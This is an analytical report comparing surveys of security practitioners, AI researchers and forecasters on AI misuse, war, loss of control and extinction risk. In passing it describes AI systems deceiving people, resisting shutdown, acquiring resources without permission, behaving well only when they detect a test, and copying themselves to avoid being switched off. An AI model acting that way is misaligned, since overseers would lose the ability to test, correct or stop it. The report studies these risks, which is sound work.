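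A hypothetical respondent shows how one person can hold all these views. She sees a 33 percent chance that AI operates outside human control by 2036, mainly because she expects government agencies to stop checking what their systems do. She thinks such a loss of control would have a 3 percent chance of leading to ten million deaths, which adds about one percentage point to her estimate of catastrophe. IST asked about any catastrophe caused by AI, so she adds another point for a pandemic engineered with AI's help and another for a war that starts with a false warning, for a total of 3 percent. She thinks one in ten of these catastrophes would leave no survivors, so her estimate for extinction is 0.3 percent.

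These answers depend on her belief that 97 percent of the ways of losing control would kill fewer than ten million people. That belief is easy to defend for a gradual handover in government offices, but much harder for a hostile superintelligence that nobody can stop. The large gap between the practitioners' estimates for loss of control and for catastrophe is therefore another sign that many of them had a milder event in mind.

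Another possibility is that the 26 percent who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe are largely those who gave high probabilities for loss of control, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how answers to the two questions are related.

Estimates also depend on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent by 2050 if AI advances slowly and 5 percent if it advances rapidly. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about eighty times IST's threshold. A catastrophe that meets IST's lower threshold must be at least as likely, yet many practitioners gave it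 only a 1 to 5 percent chance, so they do not look unusually alarmed on this question.

### Is the risk higher than they would accept?

IST opened its press release with the finding that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leadership in AI. The finding compares each respondent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they said society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

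Respondents differed widely on the highest risk they would accept. Thirty-five percent set their limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave a concrete answer to both questions, and IST's headline figure of 61 percent is a share of that group.

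| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People (approximate) | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 45% | 25 | 23% |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 | 8% |
| Below | 39% | 22 | 20% |
| No answer to one or both questions | – | 55 | 50% |

The 61 percent is about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took part. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 31 percent, if everyone else would have put the risk below their limit, to 80 percent, if no one else would have. Nothing published shows whether people who gave two numbers were more worried than those who didn't.

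The nine people in the middle row are also uncertain cases, because respondents chose ranges instead of exact figures. Someone who estimates the risk at 2 percent and would accept 4 percent gives the same pair of answers as someone who estimates 4 percent and would accept 2. Only the 25 people in the top row definitely put the risk above the level they would accept. They are a minority even of the 56, and only slightly outnumber the 22 who put it below.

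Those 25 people may not want the United States to slow down. One of them might estimate the risk at 5 percent and accept only 1 percent, but believe it would rise to 6 percent if a less careful country took the lead. She would consider the risk unacceptable and still want the United States to stay ahead. To identify people like her, IST would have had to ask both how large the risk is and how much American policy changes it.

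In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, compare the exercise to a problem the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to weigh the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. But nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way physicists could calculate much of the answer to Compton's problem, and no single government can call off the development of AI as one could have called off the bomb test.

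### Would there be a warning, and could anyone act on it?

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. Warning signs of AGI are different from warning signs of a loss of control, though Shanahan and Reiner write as though the disagreement were about the latter. A company could announce AGI and still not know that its model was deceiving it, and a ministry could gradually lose control of its own work while using systems well below human level.

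Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly had already proposed seven signs that humans may be losing control of an AI system, including the system deceiving people, acting to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. According to the February paper, researchers have seen all seven in experiments or in real use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also set out a scale of warning levels, from normal operation at level 0 to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrections no longer work.

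Warning signs of lost control exist, but practitioners agreed that there is no framework, threshold or process for deciding how to respond to them. If a model lies to its testers, for example, its developer could retrain it, delay it or release it anyway, and a government that learned of the lie might have no legal power to make that choice for the company. One practitioner expected warning signs to appear but doubted that people would be prepared for the larger event.

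IST asked the 42 people who answered the cyber section to suppose that an AI system in cyberspace had gone beyond what it was meant to do, and to rate their confidence that its operators could bring it back under control. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48 percent, said it "depends entirely on implementation."

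This is a reasonable answer. An operator may be able to stop an agent in minutes if it runs on one company's servers and uses passwords the operator can cancel. But if the agent can rent computers, create accounts and copy itself, the operator may not even know where it is running. The people who build the system make these choices before anything goes wrong, so much of the work of regaining control has to happen in advance.

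### Speed, safety and safeguards

Despite these doubts, the practitioners do not clearly want AI development to slow down. When IST asked how to balance speed against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the three-point difference amounts to three or four people. Better evidence of caution is that 12 percent strongly prioritised safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed.

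Respondents had a clearer view of which systems they did not want. IST asked them which combination of autonomy and purpose developers should prioritise:

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 22% | 28% |
| High autonomy | 28% | 10% |

A general-purpose system with low autonomy might answer questions on any subject but leave every action to a person. A narrow system with high autonomy might block attacks on one computer network without asking permission. Each got 28 percent, so respondents objected to combining autonomy and generality in one system rather than to either one alone. This makes sense as a concern about control. A narrow system can go wrong in only a limited number of ways, and a system that only gives advice needs a person to act on it, but a general-purpose, highly autonomous system has neither limit.

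The practitioners' least popular option is also the kind of system that the leading AI companies are building. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly describe how general-purpose models have developed in five years from text generators into agents that complete long tasks on their own.

Respondents were more positive about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give different figures in their detailed finding and summary for the share who rated each safeguard four or five out of five. A dash means the detailed finding gives no figure.

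| Safeguard | Detailed finding | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing and evaluation | 74% | 79% |
| Technical safeguards | 69% | 74% |
| Operational governance | – | 71% |
| International coordination | – | 44% |

The summary may leave out people who answered "unsure". If 6 percent were unsure about testing, for example, 74 percent of all respondents would equal 79 percent of those who gave a rating. The order is the same in both versions.

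Testing is a good way to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can write code that exploits a software flaw, but it is less reliable for finding out whether people will be able to control the model later. In the February paper, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then act differently in a power station or a military headquarters. Independent government testers, whom many respondents want, could miss this as easily as the companies do. Monitoring models after release would catch some of these cases, and respondents also rated monitoring and reporting highly.

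## What do machine learning researchers say about the same dangers?

Machine learning researchers worry more about misuse of AI than about losing control of it, and they worry most about disinformation. But when asked directly, most say there is at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The main surveys have hardly asked them about war between states.

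### How likely do they think extinction is?

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023 they emailed 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For the first, they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the second, each respondent got one of three wordings at random, all about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

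| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

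The figure in the third row should not be higher than the one in the second, because dying out after losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The third figure is probably higher because naming a cause made the event easier to imagine.

The medians make this effect look larger than it is. Because respondents favour round numbers, a rise from 47 to 51 percent in the share who answered 10 percent or more moved the median from 5 to 10 percent.

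Because of the reversal, we also can't tell how much of the risk researchers attribute to misuse and war. The second row covers every way AI could end humanity, including an engineered virus or a nuclear war, while the third covers only loss of control. Subtracting the third from the second should give that amount, but the result is negative.

"Disempowerment" is vague as well. Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the group's October 2025 *FAQ*, she accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low.

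Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

A similar survey, begun in autumn 2019, found less worry. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 373 researchers the question about long-run outcomes for *Forecasting AI Progress*. According to Grace and colleagues, the researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both teams surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences, so a gap of a few percentage points may mean very little.

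### What kind of AI do they expect?

Other answers from 2023 help explain why many researchers take loss of control seriously. Respondents judged how likely it is that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues report that 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some will find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some will often surprise humans.

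The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance, but that trait would be dangerous even if only a few systems had it.

Sixty-one percent of the researchers surveyed also thought it unlikely that users in 2028 will be able to learn a typical advanced AI system's true reasons for a choice. A commander who receives a recommendation to fire from such a system would be in the same position.

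Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other AI problems. Respondents were much less sure that it is urgent. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 30 percent less valuable.

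### Which harms deserve the most concern?

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These five got the most votes for "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
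| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Misuse dominates this list, and the two scenarios about loss of control ranked much lower. Grace and colleagues ordered all eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh. A slower version, in which systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce the human role in decisions, came tenth, behind people spending less time with one another because of AI.

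For each scenario, including those ranked low, more than 30 percent of researchers called for substantial or extreme concern. The scale mixes likelihood with severity, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. A respondent could give false information the top rating because it was already spreading in 2023, and give a lower rating to an AI catastrophe that she thought far worse but improbable.

None of the eleven scenarios was about war between states.

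### Do the extinction questions plant the idea?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes criticisms of the survey from some AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objected that some questions made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone.

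Dietterich is right about the assumption, but his point affects only the first row of the table on extinction. The other three wordings do not include the assumption, and their medians are at least as high.

The charge of suggestion is harder to answer. Most of AI Impacts' replies address a different charge, that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5 percent even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question had been the least worried. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so campaigners can't have produced that figure.

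These are good replies to the objection about who took part. But all four wordings mention extinction, so if that word raises estimates, it could have raised them in every row. And people who have never thought about a subject are the most likely to take a hint from the question. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a higher median, 9 percent. This is some evidence that thinking more about it doesn't bring the estimate down to zero, though people who are already worried are also more likely to think about AI risk.

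The critics' best evidence is an experiment with college graduates. Ezra Karger and colleagues showed some of them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". These people put the risk of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower than people who got the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. This reply addresses rounding, but the examples may also have changed what people thought. Giving a few hundred AI researchers the same examples and answer format would be a cheap way to find out whether they react similarly.

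Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey that avoided the word "extinction". Of the 327 researchers in computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) who responded, 36 percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is close to the 38 to 51 percent who gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10 percent chance in 2023. However, "plausible" could mean almost any probability, and only about 5 percent of the target group took part.

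Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Her criticism about the ethics conferences is still valid, because researchers who study discrimination or surveillance might well rank the dangers differently.

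Grace defends the questions partly by explaining that she wanted to check the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, even if the 5 percent figure is only a rough guess.

### What do researchers mention without a list?

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London (UCL) survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The survey gave no list of answers to choose from, which avoided suggesting any to the researchers. Karanam and her colleagues read 3,718 responses and sorted them by topic.

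| Topic | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

Karanam calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk. The question asked about researchers' greatest worry, and few named extinction, but that doesn't show they think it unlikely. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent may still answer "fake election videos" if she sees them every week.

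The low figure for existential risk also depends on how the team divided the topics. Loss of control, as this report uses the term, covers at least four of them (existential risk, alignment and control, lack of human oversight, and disempowerment), which total at most 10.3 percent, about the same as malicious use alone. The misuse topics (malicious use, misinformation, manipulation and fraud) total at most 22.2 percent, so misuse probably still leads by about two to one. These totals are upper limits because one response could count under several topics, and the percentages in the full list add up to about 137.

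The boundaries between topics are also blurred. "Misuse" is supposed to mean incorrect or inappropriate use, but its sample answer is a warning about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents described a particular case, which left their meaning unclear.

Low participation is a bigger weakness in the UCL survey than in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey and has an interest in the comparison, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 percent. With so few people responding, researchers with strong opinions could easily be overrepresented.

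### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Statement | Share who agreed |
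|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

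Field finds two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that humans can switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and give safety research higher priority.

The main disagreement is over whether people could switch off an AI system that misbehaves. On the tool view, an engineer can cut the power, as with a faulty lift. On the agent view, a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It might copy itself elsewhere or hide its behaviour until nobody can stop it. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying on and acquiring resources.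 Sixty-three percent of Field's respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

The respondents least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain these concepts better. This could help, but the familiarity may be a result of the worry, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

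The two outlooks are overlapping tendencies. At least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. Safety researchers disagreed most strongly that we can always turn AI off, but the published shares for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, only eight of whom worked on safety.

This dispute is only about loss of control. Someone certain that AI will remain a tool can still fear how a terrorist or an army will use it.

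### What did the panel of 272 experts say?

MIT's Delphi study of 272 experts covered more dangers than any of these surveys. In three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Three tied as most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. The centralisation of power and false information came next.

The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A loss of over $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, so not all of these would be deadly. For example, a cyberattack that shut down banks for weeks could cost that much and kill very few people.

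The panel then assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics dropped out of the group above 10 percent, so the experts apparently thought modest measures could do a lot to restrain a race between developers or states.

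These categories do not match the division into misuse, war and loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and loss of control. One panellist described such capabilities as difficult to "predict and control" and in the next sentence warned of catastrophic misuse.

The panel also rated national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and finance. MIT's definition of the sector covers the armed forces but does not mention diplomats. One expert thought national security was exposed both because enemies can attack it with AI and because failures of its own AI could have international consequences.

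These views come from a mixed panel and shouldn't be treated as those of machine learning researchers. MIT's project page lists policymakers, corporate risk managers, safety experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and university professors and researchers, but doesn't give the number of panellists from each group. Only the institutes and universities are likely to have supplied many technical researchers, and some of the academics probably work on law or policy.

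### What do AI researchers think about war?

About seven people, or 0.2 percent of the UCL responses, mentioned geopolitics. A few more may have had war in mind when they cited malicious use, since the sample answer for that category lists armed forces alongside "bad actors" and "profit-hungry corporations". Even so, researchers rarely named conflict between states as their biggest worry.

The most detailed evidence on machine learning researchers' views of military AI is seven years old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 of them completed at least part of the survey. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to work on other military uses, especially logistics.

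Machine learning researchers also rated how much they trusted various institutions to manage AI in the public interest. International and scientific organisations received high ratings, most Western technology companies received moderate ones, and national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook received low ones. A researcher who distrusts armies may consider military AI a kind of misuse, even when a democratic government is responsible for it.

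None of this shows whether researchers expect AI to cause wars. A person can oppose building a weapon because it might kill civilians and still think it has no effect on whether states fight. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT, when military use of AI seemed more distant to most researchers.

A smaller group answered a question that did compare war with misuse and loss of control. In August 2020, 75 researchers who specialised in AI safety and governance, out of 135 invited, imagined that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its future prospects. They then divided the probability among several causes:

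| Cause of the catastrophe | Type |
|---|---|
| A single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over | Loss of control |
| Many AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically | Loss of control |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Loss of control |
| Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse | War |
| People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war | Misuse |

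The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. These specialists therefore considered war and misuse each about as likely as any single form of loss of control. But the three forms of loss of control together had a median of 50 percent, so loss of control was still their leading concern.

Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Because they were told to assume a catastrophe, the results do not show how likely they thought one was. A respondent who put the chance at one in a thousand and another who put it at one in two could have given the same answers about its causes.

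### Have researchers become more worried since 2023?

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives more recent forecasts, though it includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may be growing. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 percent the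 current pace, and 38 percent a faster one.

The two questions are different, so the gap between 35 percent and more than half only roughly shows how far opinion has moved. Researchers could also want a slower pace without thinking extinction has become more likely. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

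## Where do security experts and AI researchers really differ?

Most of the apparent differences between security experts and AI researchers could come from how the surveys asked their questions. The difference most likely to be real is over human extinction, which AI researchers rate as more likely, though question wording could explain much of that gap too. Security experts put misuse first, but so do others. The security experts surveyed expected AGI earlier than AI researchers did.

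### The closest matching questions

The table pairs the nearest equivalents from different surveys. The security column comes from IST's 2026 survey of practitioners. The other column comes from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of published AI researchers, or from MIT's mixed panel of late 2025 where that is a closer match.

| Topic | Security practitioners, 2026 | AI researchers or experts | Could the question explain the gap? |
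|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 72% put "adversarial misuse" in their top three threats to the US | 27% put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three concerns (MIT, 2025) | Yes: different lists, and a national frame |
| Disinformation | 51% put automated disinformation in their top three | 22% put disinformation and influence in their top three (MIT, 2025) | Yes: different lists |
| War between states | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of US-China escalation | No comparable question | No gap to explain |
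| Loss of control | Median 33% that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 10% that inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (2023) | Yes: different events |
| Extinction | Most say below 1% within 50 years | Median 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years (2023) | Largely: period, event and answer format |
| Arrival of AGI | Median 2032 for human level in all domains | Median 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply (2023) | Largely: definition and date |

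The row on loss of control is the least useful for comparison because the practitioners were judging a milder event than MIT's panel was. The panel estimated about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people don't want), compared with 21 percent from weapons and cyberattacks. IST did not ask practitioners to divide their estimate of catastrophe by cause, so they gave no comparable figures.

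### Is it only security experts who put misuse first?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a question in nearly the same format as IST's. MIT's panellists picked, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the next five years. More of them chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) than any other risk, while 23.5 percent chose the centralisation of power, 22.1 percent chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6 percent each chose dangerous capabilities and the loss of "consensus reality".

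The practitioners' 72 percent is far higher, but the length of the list has a large effect on such figures. When respondents choose three of 24 risks, the average risk gets 12.5 percent, so weapons and cyberattacks got about twice the average. If they chose three from a list of ten, the average would be 30 percent, and the same level of concern would produce about 64 percent.

How a list divides up the dangers also affects which one ranks first. MIT listed deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of what is true separately. If it had merged them, the combined entry could have scored as much as 44 percent, well ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. If it had also merged the weapons entry with the one for dangerous capabilities, that entry could have reached 48 percent and returned to first place. These are upper limits, because some panellists may have chosen both entries in a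 pair.

Misuse ranks at or near the top of most groups' concerns. The published AI researchers, who rated eleven scenarios separately, were most concerned about false information, which is misuse when people spread it on purpose. The clearest exception is the small group of AI safety and governance specialists surveyed in 2020, who put loss of control first. The surveys can't show whether misuse leads by a wider margin among security experts than among the other groups.

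The two communities also overlap. Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the IST survey, co-wrote the MIT paper, and many of that paper's authors served on the panel.

### Do security experts expect AGI later?

The security practitioners surveyed expected AGI sooner than the AI researchers did, even though security officials see how slowly large institutions take up new technology. The practitioners' median date was 2032, compared with 2047 for the researchers. Among the Atlantic Council's respondents, a separate group, 58 percent expected AGI by 2036.

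Part of the 15-year gap comes from when the researchers were surveyed. They answered in October 2023, and their median forecast was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. The researchers would probably give an earlier date if asked now.

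The definition could easily account for the rest of the gap. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The change in wording moved the median by 69 years, more than four times the gap between the researchers and the practitioners.

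The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in the same spring as the practitioners, and its median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The surveys were too close together for timing to explain the gap between the two groups, but the wording of the panel's question can explain it. The question set a demanding standard for performance and cost, and it asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts may argue for years about whether a system qualifies, so a forecast of their agreement could be much later than a forecast of the system itself.

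No survey, then, supports the idea that security experts expect AGI later. Whether they really expect it sooner is an open question.

### Do AI researchers really worry more about extinction?

A rough calculation suggests that the wording could explain much of the gap in the table. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, 5 percent in 100 years would be about 2.5 percent in 50. If half of that were literal extinction and half disempowerment, the researchers' figure for extinction alone would be about 1.25 percent, only just above the range that most practitioners chose.

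Both assumptions are guesses, and the difference in answer formats adds uncertainty. IST offered a range below 1 percent, which made a very small probability easy to choose, while the AI researchers had to type in a number.

The difference may still be real, because the practitioners expected AGI earlier, which should have raised their risk estimates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if it advances rapidly, and about 30 percent if it advances slowly. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt.

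If practitioners expect powerful AI sooner but think extinction is less likely, they must be more confident about what happens after it arrives. They may think that people will notice the danger in time, that states will keep enough control to respond, or that killing everyone is very hard. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagreed on a similar point. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Whether governments would act in time is a question about politics as much as about AI. Practitioners may know more about it than computer scientists do, but they may also be too confident in the institutions where they have spent their careers.

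### What happens when everyone gets the same questions?

A better way to compare groups is to ask them all the same questions in the same month. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the forecasts above, has done this since June 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says that little earlier work had systematically mapped the views of experts and the public.

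The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* covers the first three surveys. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy at organisations such as RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. The panel also included 60 "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

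The four groups of experts gave very similar forecasts. The institute compared every pair of groups on every question about the extent of AI progress, which made 408 comparisons. Only 32, or 7.8 percent, showed a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen might reflect a few real differences, but they could also be due to chance, because the same people answered all the questions and so the comparisons aren't independent.

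A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the groups agree. If 50 percent of the computer scientists and 62 percent of the policy experts accepted a statement, the gap would not be statistically significant in groups of this size. But the panel is large enough to detect some disagreements. Comparing the 60 superforecasters with all the experts has about the same statistical power as comparing the computer scientists with the policy experts. The superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about three in ten forecasts, usually because they expected less progress.

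Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. For example, a quarter of the experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up at least 50 percent of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter forecast 10 percent or less. Knowing whether someone was an economist or a computer scientist would not help much in guessing whether their forecast was high or low.

LEAP is the strongest evidence against a deep divide between professions, but it doesn't settle whether security experts differ from AI researchers. Its policy group is made up of AI policy specialists, some at organisations that study little else, such as Epoch AI. Few are likely to be generals or intelligence officers. Mauro reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the IST report, said at its launch that her institute had found national security staff very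 difficult to reach.

The first three surveys were also about progress, science and the spread of AI, not misuse or war. The institute has since asked the panel about security and geopolitics and about catastrophic risk. Its summary of the catastrophe survey combines all the experts into one group, so it lacks the comparison that matters most here, between security experts and AI researchers.

LEAP has had problems with question wording too. Its launch report presented a forecast of what other panellists would say as the panellists' own probability for an event, and the institute revised the report after readers objected. The AGI question has a similar form, so the median of 2050 should be read with the same distinction in mind.

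### Did experts agree after they argued?

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

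Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts, on average, put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, while the superforecasters put it at 1 percent. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers.

Months of discussion did not narrow the gap between the groups, which suggests that they differed in how they reason about events that have never happened, and not only in which facts they had. A superforecaster may start from the observation that predicted catastrophes rarely occur, while an expert may start from a way the catastrophe could happen and ask what would prevent it. Neither can refute the other with evidence available today, and nobody can yet be rewarded for an accurate forecast about 2100.

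The tournament also allows a very small comparison between AI specialists and other experts. Participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, will say by a certain year that AGI exists.

| Who answered | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
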